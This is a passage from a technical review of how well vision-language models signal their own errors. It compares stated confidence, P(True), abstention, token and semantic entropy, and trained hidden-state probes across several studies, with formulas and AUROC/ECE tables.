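The models were about equally accurate, so the difference in calibration comes from their stated confidence. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro also introduced the net calibration error, a signed version of the ECE that shows the direction of the error. For both models, it had the same magnitude as the ECE and indicated overconfidence, so accuracy did not exceed confidence in any bin.

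GPT-4V scored better partly because it abstained. When it was shown a large flock of birds, it said it couldn't count them and gave a confidence of 0%, which Groot and Valdenegro-Toro treat as perfect calibration. Gemini answered 100 birds with 80% confidence. But on a picture of five octopuses, GPT-4V counted one and Gemini two, both with 100% confidence. The test used few photographs and ran each model only once, so it is better evidence of overconfidence in general than of the exact gap between the two models. Both models are also several generations old.

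The same paper shows overconfidence on text tasks too. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both had an average confidence of 99.8%, but GPT-4 got 93% right and GPT-3.5 only 25%. But GPT-4 was underconfident when judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, with 92% accuracy and 78.5% average confidence. The photograph and text tasks differ too much in difficulty to show whether images make overconfidence worse.

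Later studies found similar results, according to other researchers' summaries. Seifi and colleagues list *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan and colleagues, 2025) among several papers that found vision-language models overconfident when they state their confidence as a number. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also cite it, along with *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), in which Dang and colleagues tried to unify written and token-level confidence. Khanmohammadi and colleagues take these papers to show that neither better prompts nor temperature scaling, which rescales confidence with a single constant, solves the problem.

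Seifi and colleagues' results show why rescaling can't do much. Of the replies with a readable confidence score, 80.7% gave the maximum. Rescaling lowers all of those scores by the same amount, so the right and wrong answers stay tied.

Ties explain only part of the poor AUROC, which averages 0.60. Another 9.6% of replies had no readable figure, so out of every 100, roughly 73 give the maximum, 10 are unreadable and 17 give something lower. The models get about 61 of the 100 questions right. If all 27 replies below the maximum (counting the unreadable ones) were wrong, the AUROC would be about 0.85. The measured average is much lower, so many of those 27 must be correct.

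Larger models aren't reliably better at stating their confidence. The share of stated confidence figures that are the maximum rises from 56% in Qwen2-VL-2B to 84% in Qwen2-VL-72B, but falls from 91% to 74% between the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models. In the Qwen3-VL series, the share of unreadable replies grows with size, from 3.5% to 16.3%.

Written percentages do worst on multiple-choice questions, with an average AUROC of 0.58 on ScienceQA and 0.55 on MMMU. In Vashurin and colleagues' text benchmark, verbalized confidence beat sampling on multiple-choice questions, but sampling does much better on these image questions. This hints that the ranking of methods changes between text and images, although the models and metrics also differ.

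VLCB's Self-Probing does slightly better, with an average AUROC of 0.656 and a range from 0.59 on Qwen3-VL-8B to 0.71 on InternVL3.5-14B. The models are still overconfident when asked in a separate query, since nearly all of their confidence figures are above 80%. Self-Probing's average ECE of 0.275 is close to the 0.29 that Seifi and colleagues report for written percentages before recalibration.

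### P(True) improves with model size

Seifi and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.71 for P(True). A model that would write "100%" for almost everything can still give "True" a probability of 0.97 for one answer and 0.71 for another, which is enough to rank the two answers. The raw probabilities are not well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.25.

P(True) was also the only one of the leading methods tested to improve clearly with model size. Its average AUROC was 0.66 for the 2B models, 0.71 for the 7B to 8B models, and 0.75 for the 26B to 72B models. The largest model beat the smallest in all four generations, most clearly in InternVL2 (0.61 to 0.74) and Qwen2-VL (0.65 to 0.77). In InternVL3.5, the 2B and 8B models both scored 0.71, and only the 38B model did better.

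The form of the answer also matters. P(True) averaged 0.63 on the short version of MM-Vet and 0.73 on the long version, while accuracy hardly changed (55.4% and 54.6%). Seifi and colleagues argue that a single word gives the model little to evaluate. This can't fully explain the difference, because P(True) does well on some very short answers. When they removed the answer options from ScienceQA and MMMU, so that the model had to supply a brief answer itself, P(True) fell only from 0.72 to 0.70.

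The size trend also fits Vashurin and colleagues' suspicion that P(True) did poorly on text because their models were too small. If P(True) does poorly on images, the cause may therefore be the model's size rather than the image.

### Two results for the same model

VLCB's results for P(True) are much worse. The average AUROC is 0.557, and the best of the five models, InternVL3.5-14B, reaches only 0.595. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Gemma-3-27B, the largest model in VLCB, scores 0.568, while Seifi and colleagues got 0.71 and 0.74 from the 8B and 38B models of the same InternVL3.5 series.

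Qwen3-VL-8B appears in both studies. The table gives its AUROC on each of Seifi and colleagues' test sets and on VLCB's pooled questions. The last column combines Seifi and colleagues' written percentage with VLCB's Self-Probing.

| Test set | Form of answer | P(True) | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Multiple choice | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| MMMU | Multiple choice | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| MM-Vet | Short | 0.66 | 0.59 |
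| FSVQA | One sentence | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| MM-Vet, long version | Detailed | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-Bench | Detailed | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Average of the six | | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| VLCB, pooled | Mostly one or two words | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The two studies' results are close for stated percentages but differ by 0.17 for P(True). If VLCB's questions made errors harder to detect in general, both methods should have scored worse. The questions also aren't much harder to answer, since the model gets 68.7% of them right, compared with an average of 65.8% on the other six sets.

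Short answers are one possible cause of the gap. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers in VLCB average 2.2 words, and only 1.1 on GQA, the largest dataset. But its P(True) score on the short version of MM-Vet is 0.66, so brevity probably explains only part of the gap.

Pooling datasets could also lower the AUROC. In an invented example, P(True) is 0.9 for correct answers and 0.8 for wrong ones on one dataset, and 0.4 and 0.3 on another. The ranking is perfect within each dataset, but if all four groups are the same size, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the correct answers at 0.4 rank below the wrong ones at 0.8. Seifi and colleagues' results suggest that the level of P(True) does shift between datasets in this way. A single threshold they chose on a mixture of benchmarks correctly classified only 68.3% of Qwen3-VL-8B's ScienceQA answers as reliable or unreliable, while accepting every answer would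 have been correct for 89.9%.

VLCB's calibration figures suggest that Qwen3-VL-8B also put nearly all the probability on "False" for a substantial share of its own correct answers. P(True) has a Brier score of 0.442 on this model, while a constant score of 1 for every answer would get 0.313, the share of wrong answers. P(True) can only do worse than that by giving low scores to many correct answers, so overconfidence can't be the main fault. Its ECE, at 0.439, is almost identical to its Brier score. The two are equal when every score is exactly 0 or 1, and VLCB's calibration chart for all five models together shows most P(True) scores in the lowest and highest fifths of the scale.

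This may reflect how the model behaves with one-word answers, or how the program reads the probabilities. If the program counted only the token "True" when the model was about to write "(A", the score would be close to 0 whether the answer was right or wrong. Seifi and colleagues also had to switch off the usual sampling filters, which would have fixed the scores at 0.5 or 1. Details like these can make P(True) useless without affecting a percentage that the model writes out.

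Yes-or-no questions may add to the problem. POPE makes up 29% of VLCB, and the correct answer to half of POPE's questions is "no". If an image has no spoon, "no" is the correct answer to "Is there a spoon in the image?", but a model asked whether that answer is true or false might choose "False" because there is no spoon. None of Seifi and colleagues' test sets consists of yes-or-no questions with one-word answers.

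These explanations are untested, since neither study ran the other's procedure on its own questions. The most direct check would be to run both procedures on the same GQA and POPE answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, score each dataset separately, and then repeat the test with full-sentence answers. Until someone does this, VLCB is weak evidence for its conclusion that confidence signals from prompts or output probabilities are insufficient without access to a model's internal states. Still, a method that fails this badly in one reasonable-looking setup is risky to use without first checking it on labelled examples.

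### Permission to answer "unknown"

According to Seifi and colleagues, *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Uncertain Inputs?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2025) showed that prompting models to abstain makes them more robust. In Seifi and colleagues' own tests, abstention has an average AUROC of 0.60, the same as written percentages, but for a different reason.

A yes-or-no flag can reach a high AUROC only if it catches a large share of the wrong answers. If a model abstains on a fraction *a* of the questions and would get a larger fraction *e* wrong, the best possible result is for every abstention to fall on a wrong answer:

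$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\frac{a}{2e}$$

The table compares this limit with the measured AUROC. The limits are approximate because they use abstention and error rates averaged over the twelve models.

| Test set | Abstention rate | Error rate | Measured AUROC | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4.8% | 15.1% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| MMMU | 6.2% | 54.2% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| MM-Vet | 16.8% | 44.6% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
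| FSVQA | 13.3% | 31.3% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| MM-Vet, long version | 3.3% | 45.4% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 5.6% | 43.4% | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The measured AUROC is close to the limit on every set. Almost all abstentions are on answers marked wrong, and the AUROC is low mainly because the models rarely abstain. On MMMU, for instance, they get more than half the questions wrong but abstain on only 6%.

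The grading may partly explain this precision. A judge that compares "unknown" with a reference answer will normally mark it wrong. If the judge graded the replies to the abstention prompt, nearly every abstention would count as a detected error, even on questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly. The paper lists the method as needing a single pass, which suggests that the answer and the abstention come from the same reply. A fairer test would grade the answer the model gives without the option to abstain.

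The rule for recognizing an abstention is also crude, because any reply containing the word "unknown" counts. In one FSVQA example, the question is whether there is a yellow comforter on a bed. The reply says that the comforter is white and that no yellow one is visible, then concludes that the answer is "unknown". A correct answer could also count as an abstention, since the reference answer to one LLaVA-Bench question mentions a yogurt of "unknown brand and flavor".

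How often a model abstains depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. On MM-Vet, telling the model to answer in detail cut the abstention rate from 16.8% to 3.3%. Multiple choice also seems to discourage abstention. When Seifi and colleagues removed the options from ScienceQA and MMMU, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.65. They suggest that a list of options pushes the model to commit to one, and that a single "unknown" can't express uncertainty about each of the many claims in a long answer. Abstention is better suited to questions about one fact.

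Newer and larger models use the "unknown" option more reliably, according to Seifi and colleagues. On ScienceQA, abstention has an AUROC of 0.50 for InternVL2-2B and 0.81 for InternVL3.5-38B. Their comparison of how often the flag correctly classifies ScienceQA answers as right or wrong is misleading. The rate is 15.9% for InternVL2-2B and 91.4% for Qwen2-VL-72B, but the low figure reflects the choice of threshold more than the model's use of "unknown". InternVL2-2B gets about 85% of these questions right, so a rule that flagged every answer as wrong would be correct about 15% of the time. The threshold was chosen on a mixture of benchmarks where this model is wrong about half the time, and it seems to have flagged almost every ScienceQA answer as wrong.

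## Do token probabilities and repeated sampling still reveal errors?

Token probabilities and repeated sampling both still reveal errors when the model reads an image, but how well they work depends on the length of the answer. Token entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. On short answers, it does almost as well as the best training-free method if the temperature is high enough. On long answers, it does little better than chance, while comparing the meanings of repeated samples still works fairly well. A similar pattern appears on text, so most of it probably has little to do with the image.

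### Token entropy and temperature

Before writing each token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The temperature *T* controls how the logits *z* become probabilities:

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{u}e^{z_u/T}}$$

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between logits, so the model nearly always picks the leading token. The entropy at position *l* of the answer is

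$$H_l=-\sum_{v}p_l(v)\log p_l(v)$$

and the negative log-likelihood of the token *y<sub>l</sub>* that the model actually wrote there is

$$\mathrm{NLL}_l=-\log p_l(y_l)$$

Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written at a given position, while negative log-likelihood depends only on the probability of the token it did write. Both are measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Each token in an answer has its own value, and Seifi and colleagues tried both the mean and the maximum of these values.

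Suppose only two tokens are possible, "yellow" with a logit of 2 and "green" with a logit of 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the entropy is about 0.37 nats. The negative log-likelihood is 0.13 if the model writes "yellow" and 2.13 if it writes "green". At temperature 0.1, the scaled logits are 20 and 0, "green" has a probability of about two in a billion, and the entropy is about 0.00000004 nats. Lowering the temperature therefore removes nearly all the measured uncertainty without changing the model's original logits.

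Seifi and colleagues use a temperature of 0.1 to generate the answers that users would see. They also read the probabilities after a common filter that keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90%. If one token has more than 90%, the filter drops all the others and the entropy is exactly 0. With two tokens at temperature 0.1, this happens whenever the more likely one would have had more than about 55% at temperature 1, so the entropy is above 0 only when the two are nearly tied.

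At temperature 1, the score can also reflect milder uncertainty, as long as the most likely token has a probability below 0.9. Probabilities of 0.92 and 0.9999 still get the same score, so entropy without the filter might rank answers better than these results suggest.

To measure entropy at temperature 1, the team has the model generate a second answer and discards the text. They argue that rescaling the stored logits isn't enough, because choosing a different token changes all the probabilities after it. This is true of longer answers, but the logits for the first token are the same in both passes. When a multiple-choice answer is a single number, a system could save the raw logits and compute the temperature-1 entropy from them without generating a second answer.

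### Entropy over meanings

Token entropy can be high just because there are several ways to say the same thing. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning and measuring the spread across groups. Seifi and colleagues use a separate text model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge whether one answer entails another, and they group two answers together if each entails the other.

If ten samples split 7, 2 and 1 over three meanings, the entropy of these shares is about 0.80 nats. If all ten differ in meaning, the entropy reaches its maximum of log 10, or about 2.30 nats. When token probabilities are available, as they are here, the method instead weights each sample by its length-adjusted likelihood.

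Grouping is all or nothing. "A brown dog" entails "a dog", but not the reverse, so the two go into separate groups, as "a dog" and "a bus" would. Kernel Language Entropy uses the same samples and judgments but keeps the partial matches. It builds a graph in which the weight *W<sub>ij</sub>* between samples *i* and *j* is 2 if each entails the other, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. With *D* as the diagonal matrix of each sample's total weight, it computes

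$$K=\frac{e^{-t(D-W)}}{\mathrm{tr}\,e^{-t(D-W)}},\qquad \mathrm{KLE}=-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$$

where the *λ<sub>i</sub>* are the eigenvalues of *K*, which add up to 1, and *t* is a constant that Seifi and colleagues set to 0.3. If the samples are closely connected, one eigenvalue is near 1 and the entropy is low. If they are unconnected, the eigenvalues are equal and the entropy is high.

With these settings, ten identical samples score 0.15, the lowest possible value, and ten unrelated ones score 2.30. If each of ten answers instead adds a detail to the one before, entailment holds in only one direction between any two of them. Semantic entropy based on shares is then 2.30, as if the answers had nothing in common, while Kernel Language Entropy is about 1.30.

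Each method needs eleven passes through the vision-language model, one for the answer and ten for the samples. The judge adds up to 90 calls per question, although identical answers don't need one. Kernel Language Entropy doesn't use token probabilities, so it also works on models that provide only text.

### Results by answer length

These are the average AUROCs over Seifi and colleagues' twelve models, with P(True) for comparison:

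| Method | Passes | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Mean token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel Language Entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
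| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

On short answers, raising the temperature increases the score for maximum token entropy from 0.62 to 0.75, which nearly matches Kernel Language Entropy with less than a fifth as many passes. Most of this gain must come from the probabilities being less compressed, rather than from the second answer's text being different. On ScienceQA, the score rises from 0.59 to 0.79 even though the model is told to reply with only an option number, which leaves almost no later text that could differ. Negative log-likelihood gives similar results to entropy throughout.

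On long answers, temperature makes almost no difference, and token entropy fails regardless. The two versions of MM-Vet show that answer length causes this failure. When the instruction changes from asking for a brief answer to asking for a detailed one, the score for maximum token entropy falls from 0.74 to 0.57. Semantic entropy's score barely changes (0.71 to 0.72), and Kernel Language Entropy's falls from 0.81 to 0.75 but remains the highest of the three.

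A long answer nearly always has some point where several words would do equally well, and the maximum token entropy comes from that point whether or not the choice of word affects correctness. One wrong answer on MM-Vet, where answers are long, had a maximum entropy of 2.21 nats, but this was only at the 31st percentile for the set. On ScienceQA, a wrong answer with a maximum of 0.42 nats was at the 84th percentile. Taking the mean doesn't help, because it averages the few tokens that matter with many that don't.

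The multiple-choice format has much less effect. When the team removed the options from ScienceQA and MMMU, accuracy fell from 65% to 36%, but maximum token entropy at temperature 1 rose from 0.76 to 0.79, semantic entropy from 0.74 to 0.80, and Kernel Language Entropy from 0.73 to 0.81.

Sampling has an advantage on long answers only for smaller models. Among models with 26B to 72B parameters, P(True) reaches 0.76 on long answers, compared with 0.72 for Kernel Language Entropy. The long-answer results are also less reliable than the others because answers were limited to 170 tokens. The Qwen3-VL models reached this limit on almost all the long-form prompts, so many of their scored answers were incomplete.

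### Ten samples of a one-token answer

When a model answers multiple-choice questions, its ten sampled answers fall into few groups by meaning, averaging 1.4 groups on ScienceQA and 2.3 on MMMU, compared with more than 5 on the other datasets. Seifi and colleagues describe this as a key limitation of semantic entropy, because every question whose sampled answers all agree scores 0, so the method cannot rank those questions against each other.

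But semantic entropy gets its best result, 0.79, on ScienceQA, which has the fewest groups, and token entropy gets the same result there. A small number of groups isn't a fault in itself, because the models answer 85% of these questions correctly, so their repeated answers should agree on most of them.

The two methods tie because they measure nearly the same thing here. When the answer is one token and each option is its own group, semantic entropy uses ten samples to estimate what token entropy calculates directly from the probabilities. The estimate is sometimes poor, as on a ScienceQA question about which letter on a map marks ancient Egypt. The model answered incorrectly with a token entropy of 0.42 nats, which is what an 85–15 split between two options would give. With that split, all ten samples agree about one time in five. They did here, so semantic entropy was 0.

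If this explanation is right, extra samples should help most on multiple-choice questions. Going from five samples to ten raises semantic entropy's score from 0.73 to 0.79 on ScienceQA but only from 0.69 to 0.71 on MM-Vet. Gains beyond ten samples seem small. In a separate test of the Qwen models on part of the data, the score was 0.67 with ten samples and 0.68 with twenty. The main argument against sampling on multiple-choice questions is therefore the extra computation it requires.

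### Does graded similarity explain the gain?

Kernel Language Entropy beats semantic entropy by 0.10 on the short version of MM-Vet, its largest lead on any dataset. Seifi and colleagues attribute this lead to its graded weights, which can still rank answers when the samples are scattered over many groups. Two of their examples suggest that another cause also contributes.

In one of them, InternVL2-2B was asked which country has the highest profit margin and answered "USA" instead of Australia. Its maximum token entropy at temperature 1 was 0.00, its semantic entropy was 2.30, and its Kernel Language Entropy was 0.15. A token entropy of 0.00 means that the filter left practically one choice for each token, so ten samples drawn with the same settings should all be "USA". A Kernel Language Entropy of 0.15 also means that all ten answers entail one another. But a semantic entropy of 2.30 means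 that the ten answers have ten different meanings.

The program probably put ten identical answers in ten separate groups. The paper states that it merges identical samples without using the judge, but that doesn't seem to have happened here. Another question, answered by Qwen2-VL-2B, has the same three values. Seifi and colleagues present both cases as errors that semantic entropy caught because the samples disagreed, but it probably flagged them by accident.

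Two examples can't show how common the problem is, but if it is common, it would inflate the average of 5.6 groups on MM-Vet and lower semantic entropy's AUROC there. In the results without answer options, where answers are also short and free-form, Kernel Language Entropy leads by only 0.01. The benefit of graded similarity on short answers may therefore be much smaller than 0.10.

### A near-constant confidence of 0.999

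A study of compressed models reports a more extreme failure of token probabilities. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with its weights stored in 4 bits each, so that it could run on small devices. Confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the mean negative log-likelihood put back on a scale from 0 to 1:

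$$\mathrm{conf}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{NLL}_l\Bigr)$$

On 2,000 questions from VQAv2, the model's average confidence was 0.999, but its accuracy was only 55.6%. Every answer fell in the top confidence bin, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.443. Erol concludes that the confidence score doesn't help decide which answers to accept.

The calibration is terrible, but the confidence scores may still rank correct answers above wrong ones. An average of 0.999 could come from values of 0.9999 for most correct answers and 0.998 for most wrong ones, and a threshold between those values would separate the two groups. The bins are too wide to show whether this happens, but AUROC would show it.

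Erol gives several caveats. The high values may partly be an artefact of short answers, because a model trained to follow instructions concentrates its probability on one token in these. On yes-or-no questions, the score reflects both confidence in the answer and how fluent the wording is. The comparison model, SmolVLM2-500M, differs in size, numerical precision and architecture, so Erol can't attribute the difference between the models to any one of these. Erol tested an uncompressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on blurred images, so the effect of compression on confidence is unknown.

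Short answers can't fully explain these high averages, because the same model also averaged 0.998 on 2,000 image captions, and it answers VQAv2 questions in full sentences in the study's examples. For a 20-token caption, a geometric mean of 0.998 implies a probability of about 96% for that exact wording, which is implausibly high because a picture can be described in many ways. Wang and colleagues also got useful semantic entropy scores from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so its samples vary at a higher temperature.

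Reading the probabilities after applying a low temperature would produce exactly this pattern. In the two-token example, the probability of "yellow" rises from 0.88 at temperature 1 to more than 0.999999 at 0.1. This explanation is only an inference, but recomputing the confidence for the same answers from the raw logits would be an easy way to check it.

The grading could also explain part of the gap between confidence and accuracy. An answer counts as correct only if it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it. When the reference answer is "yes", a sentence that agrees without using that word is marked wrong.

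SmolVLM2-500M's confidence scores carry very little information on VQAv2, although they look better, with a range from below 0.3 to above 0.9 and an ECE of 0.228. Erol takes this range as a sign that the scores carry some information, but accuracy stays between 42% and 50% from a confidence of 0.4 up to 0.9 and only then rises to 72%. The bin counts imply an AUROC of about 0.56. On captions, the model's confidence mostly lies between 0.3 and 0.7, although Erol counts 92% of them as correct. That figure is generous because a caption counts as correct if it shares just one content word with the reference.

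### Would the same happen on text?

A temperature of 0.1 would also collapse a text-only model's entropy, because dividing logits by 0.1 has the same effect whether or not the input includes an image. How much AUROC the model would lose depends on how often its errors involve near-ties, which still produce noticeable entropy at that temperature.

The length effect does appear on text. Vashurin and colleagues grouped the outputs of two text-only models by length and measured the prediction rejection ratio, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows their results beside the AUROCs for images, where 0.5 is chance.

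| Method | Text, 1–2 characters | Text, over about 210 characters | Images, short answers | Images, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The figures for images use temperature 1. The two scales differ, so only the direction of change is comparable. In both cases, token entropy loses most of its ability to reveal errors on long answers, while semantic entropy loses less. Methods that use graded similarity also do best on the longest text outputs.

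The text comparison is less controlled than the comparison between the two versions of MM-Vet, because its short outputs came mostly from exam and trivia questions and its long ones from tasks such as summarization and mathematics. Still, it makes it unlikely that the image causes the pattern.

Sampling also works poorly on text-only multiple-choice questions. Vashurin and colleagues found that sampling-based methods did much worse on MMLU than methods that use token probabilities. They give much the same reason as Seifi and colleagues, that samples can't differ much when answers are very short and come from a fixed list.

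On text, semantic entropy works at least as well on outputs of 86 to 210 characters (0.68 to 0.72) as on the shortest ones. But on images, it falls to 0.64 on FSVQA, where the answers are full sentences. This is its lowest result for any answer length. Neither temperature nor length explains the drop, so the image might be responsible.

FSVQA may also be an unusual test. Seifi and colleagues used only 200 of its questions, and some have no clear answer, such as whether a cat is mad or a man with a bike is tired. A model can be marked wrong on these for a reasonable opinion, and no confidence method can predict that reliably. But subjective questions can't be the whole explanation, since P(True) reaches 0.72 on the same questions.

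Confident misreadings, which the model repeats in every sample, are the clearest candidate for an effect of the image. But not every confident error on an image question is a misreading. When asked whether a door was made of wool or metal, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the same wrong answer in all ten samples, with zero entropy. When shown its own answer, it gave "True" a probability of about 0. It may have seen the door correctly but written the wrong option number, which a text-only model could also do.

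## Do signals read from hidden states carry over?

Training a probe also works on vision-language models, but the trained probes don't generalize well. On the five models in VLCB, probes rank answers much better than P(True) does on questions about everyday photographs, like the ones in their training data. On financial charts and college-level problems, P(True), which needs no training, does better. VLCB doesn't show whether a probe trained only on text would work on image questions.

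### How a probe learns to predict errors

In Qwen3-VL-8B, each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. If these numbers differ systematically between right and wrong answers, a classifier can learn the difference even when the answers read equally well.

To build a probe, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save hidden states from each run, and label each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model itself stays unchanged. The probe is a small neural network *f* that turns a hidden state *h* into one number, which the logistic function maps to a confidence between 0 and 1:

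$$\hat c=\sigma(f(h))=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f(h)}}$$

Training adjusts *f* to minimize the cross-entropy between these scores and the labels *y<sub>i</sub>*:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[w\,y_i\log\hat c_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat c_i)\bigr]$$

Khanmohammadi and colleagues set the weight *w* to the number of wrong training answers divided by the number of correct ones, so both groups count equally. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 15,495 of the 20,000 training questions correctly, which makes *w* about 0.29.

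This weighting should make a probe underconfident. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the score that minimizes the loss is *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.775, that score is only 0.5. The weighting doesn't change the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect AUROC. Calibration on GQA is much better than this suggests, with an ECE of 0.037 for SAPLMA on this model. This may be because the team keeps the version of each probe with the best mix of AUROC and ECE on the validation questions.

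### What the three probes read

P(I Know) is computed from the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the prompt. At that point the model has processed the image and the question but hasn't written anything, so a system could send a question with a low score elsewhere before generating an answer. But the score can't distinguish between two answers to the same question.

SAPLMA reads the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the answer. In VLCB's adapted version, the image and question come before the answer, so this state can reflect all three.

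InternalInspector also reads the last answer token, but at every layer. It takes three vectors from each layer: the output of the attention step, the output of the feed-forward step (which processes each token separately), and the final activation. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers and each vector holds 4,096 numbers, so the probe receives 442,368 numbers per answer. It treats the three kinds of vector as the color channels of an image and processes them with a ResNet18, a network designed for image recognition. The probe has 11.3 million trainable parameters, compared with 0.7 to 1.4 million for SAPLMA.

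### Results on five models

Probes also did well in an earlier comparison, *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which tested three kinds of method on four models and two tasks. Supervised methods, which learn from labelled answers, beat uncertainty-based and consistency-based methods in every setting.

VLCB's pooled results agree. The table gives the AUROC of each probe, with its ECE in brackets.

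| Model | P(I Know) | InternalInspector | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.785 (0.085) | 0.793 (0.074) | 0.771 (0.128) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.772 (0.075) | 0.796 (0.054) | 0.742 (0.106) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.773 (0.108) | 0.719 (0.138) | 0.725 (0.165) |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.738 (0.108) | 0.693 (0.106) | 0.654 (0.166) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.761 (0.089) | 0.742 (0.043) | 0.755 (0.046) |
| Average | 0.766 (0.093) | 0.749 (0.083) | 0.729 (0.122) |

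All three averages are well above those of P(True) (0.557) and Self-Probing (0.656). P(I Know) is the most consistent across models. InternalInspector, which reads every layer, is the best of the three on two models but falls behind on the other models.

SAPLMA's low score on InternVL3.5-14B may come from the length of the answers. That model's GQA answers average 31 words, compared with 1 to 9 for the other four models. SAPLMA uses the last token, which is usually part of the answer when the answer is one word but may be a full stop when it is a long sentence. On GQA alone, SAPLMA beats P(I Know) on three models and nearly ties on LLaVA-NeXT-13B, but on InternVL3.5-14B it scores 0.674 against 0.765. InternalInspector uses the same token and still reaches 0.728 there, perhaps because earlier layers retain more about the answer. Nobody has tested this explanation by applying SAPLMA to a different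 token.

### Does pooling flatter the probes?

A probe can raise its pooled AUROC by distinguishing easier datasets from harder ones. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues give six datasets equal weight, leaving out the 60 dialogue items, average AUROC falls to 0.684 for P(I Know), 0.657 for SAPLMA and 0.630 for InternalInspector. SAPLMA and InternalInspector also swap ranks.

These declines could have two causes. Equal weighting removes the comparisons between datasets, but it also gives more weight to small datasets, where the probes may simply do worse. The published figures make it possible to separate the two. In the four models other than Gemma-3-27B, only 22% to 25% of the pairs of a correct and a wrong answer come from the same dataset. Averaging the AUROCs of the individual datasets, weighted by their number of pairs, gives the score on those pairs alone. These are the approximate averages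 over the four models:

| Probe | All pairs (pooled) | Pairs from the same dataset | Equal weight per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(I Know) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| InternalInspector | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| SAPLMA | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Pooling adds about 0.04 to InternalInspector's score and makes almost no difference to the other two. The suspicion is therefore justified only for InternalInspector, with the exception of InternVL3.5-14B. Most of the decline under equal weighting is due to GQA's large share of the same-dataset pairs. GQA supplies more than two-thirds of them, so good results on GQA hide poor ones on other datasets.

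### Away from the training data

The results by dataset show how poor they are. This table again averages over the four models, with P(True) for comparison.

| Test set | P(I Know) | SAPLMA | InternalInspector | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (same source as the training data) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| POPE (objects in photographs) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Medical images | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
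| Financial charts | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| College problems, four options | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| College problems, ten options | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The probes do much better than P(True) on everyday photographs and much worse on college problems. On DeepSeek-VL2, P(I Know) scores only 0.42 and 0.40 on the two college sets, so it tends to give wrong answers more confidence than correct ones. The probes do poorly on these sets even though every training and test question comes with a picture. The college sets differ from the photograph sets in subject, image type and answer format, and their questions average between 54 and 78 words instead of about 9, so the results don't show which difference lowers the probes' scores.

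Khanmohammadi and colleagues give an unconvincing reason for dismissing P(True)'s good results on college problems as an artefact. They argue that its scores are nearly all high, which can produce a high AUROC by accident on a small dataset. But identical scores count as ties and pull AUROC towards 0.5, and scores that are close together can still be ranked. Each college set also has about 1,700 questions, so chance could move the AUROC by a few hundredths but not from 0.5 to above 0.7 on average over four models.

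Seifi and colleagues' results also suggest that the effect is real. They measured a P(True) AUROC of 0.69 with Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU. VLCB uses MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the same exam, and gets 0.69 with both four and ten options. Much of the two studies' disagreement about P(True) therefore comes from pooling. With equal weighting, VLCB's P(True) score for this model rises from 0.55 to 0.66. P(True) still scores low on GQA (0.61) and POPE (0.55), where most answers are very short.

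The probes are also less well calibrated outside GQA. With equal weighting, the average ECE rises to 0.213 for P(I Know), 0.229 for SAPLMA and 0.180 for InternalInspector, about twice the pooled figures. On Qwen3-VL-8B, P(I Know) has an ECE of 0.028 on POPE and 0.415 on the ten-option college problems, where the model gets 37% right. The 0.415 must be mostly overconfidence, because a probe that was only underconfident could have an ECE of at most 0.37 there.

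### How much does tuning explain?

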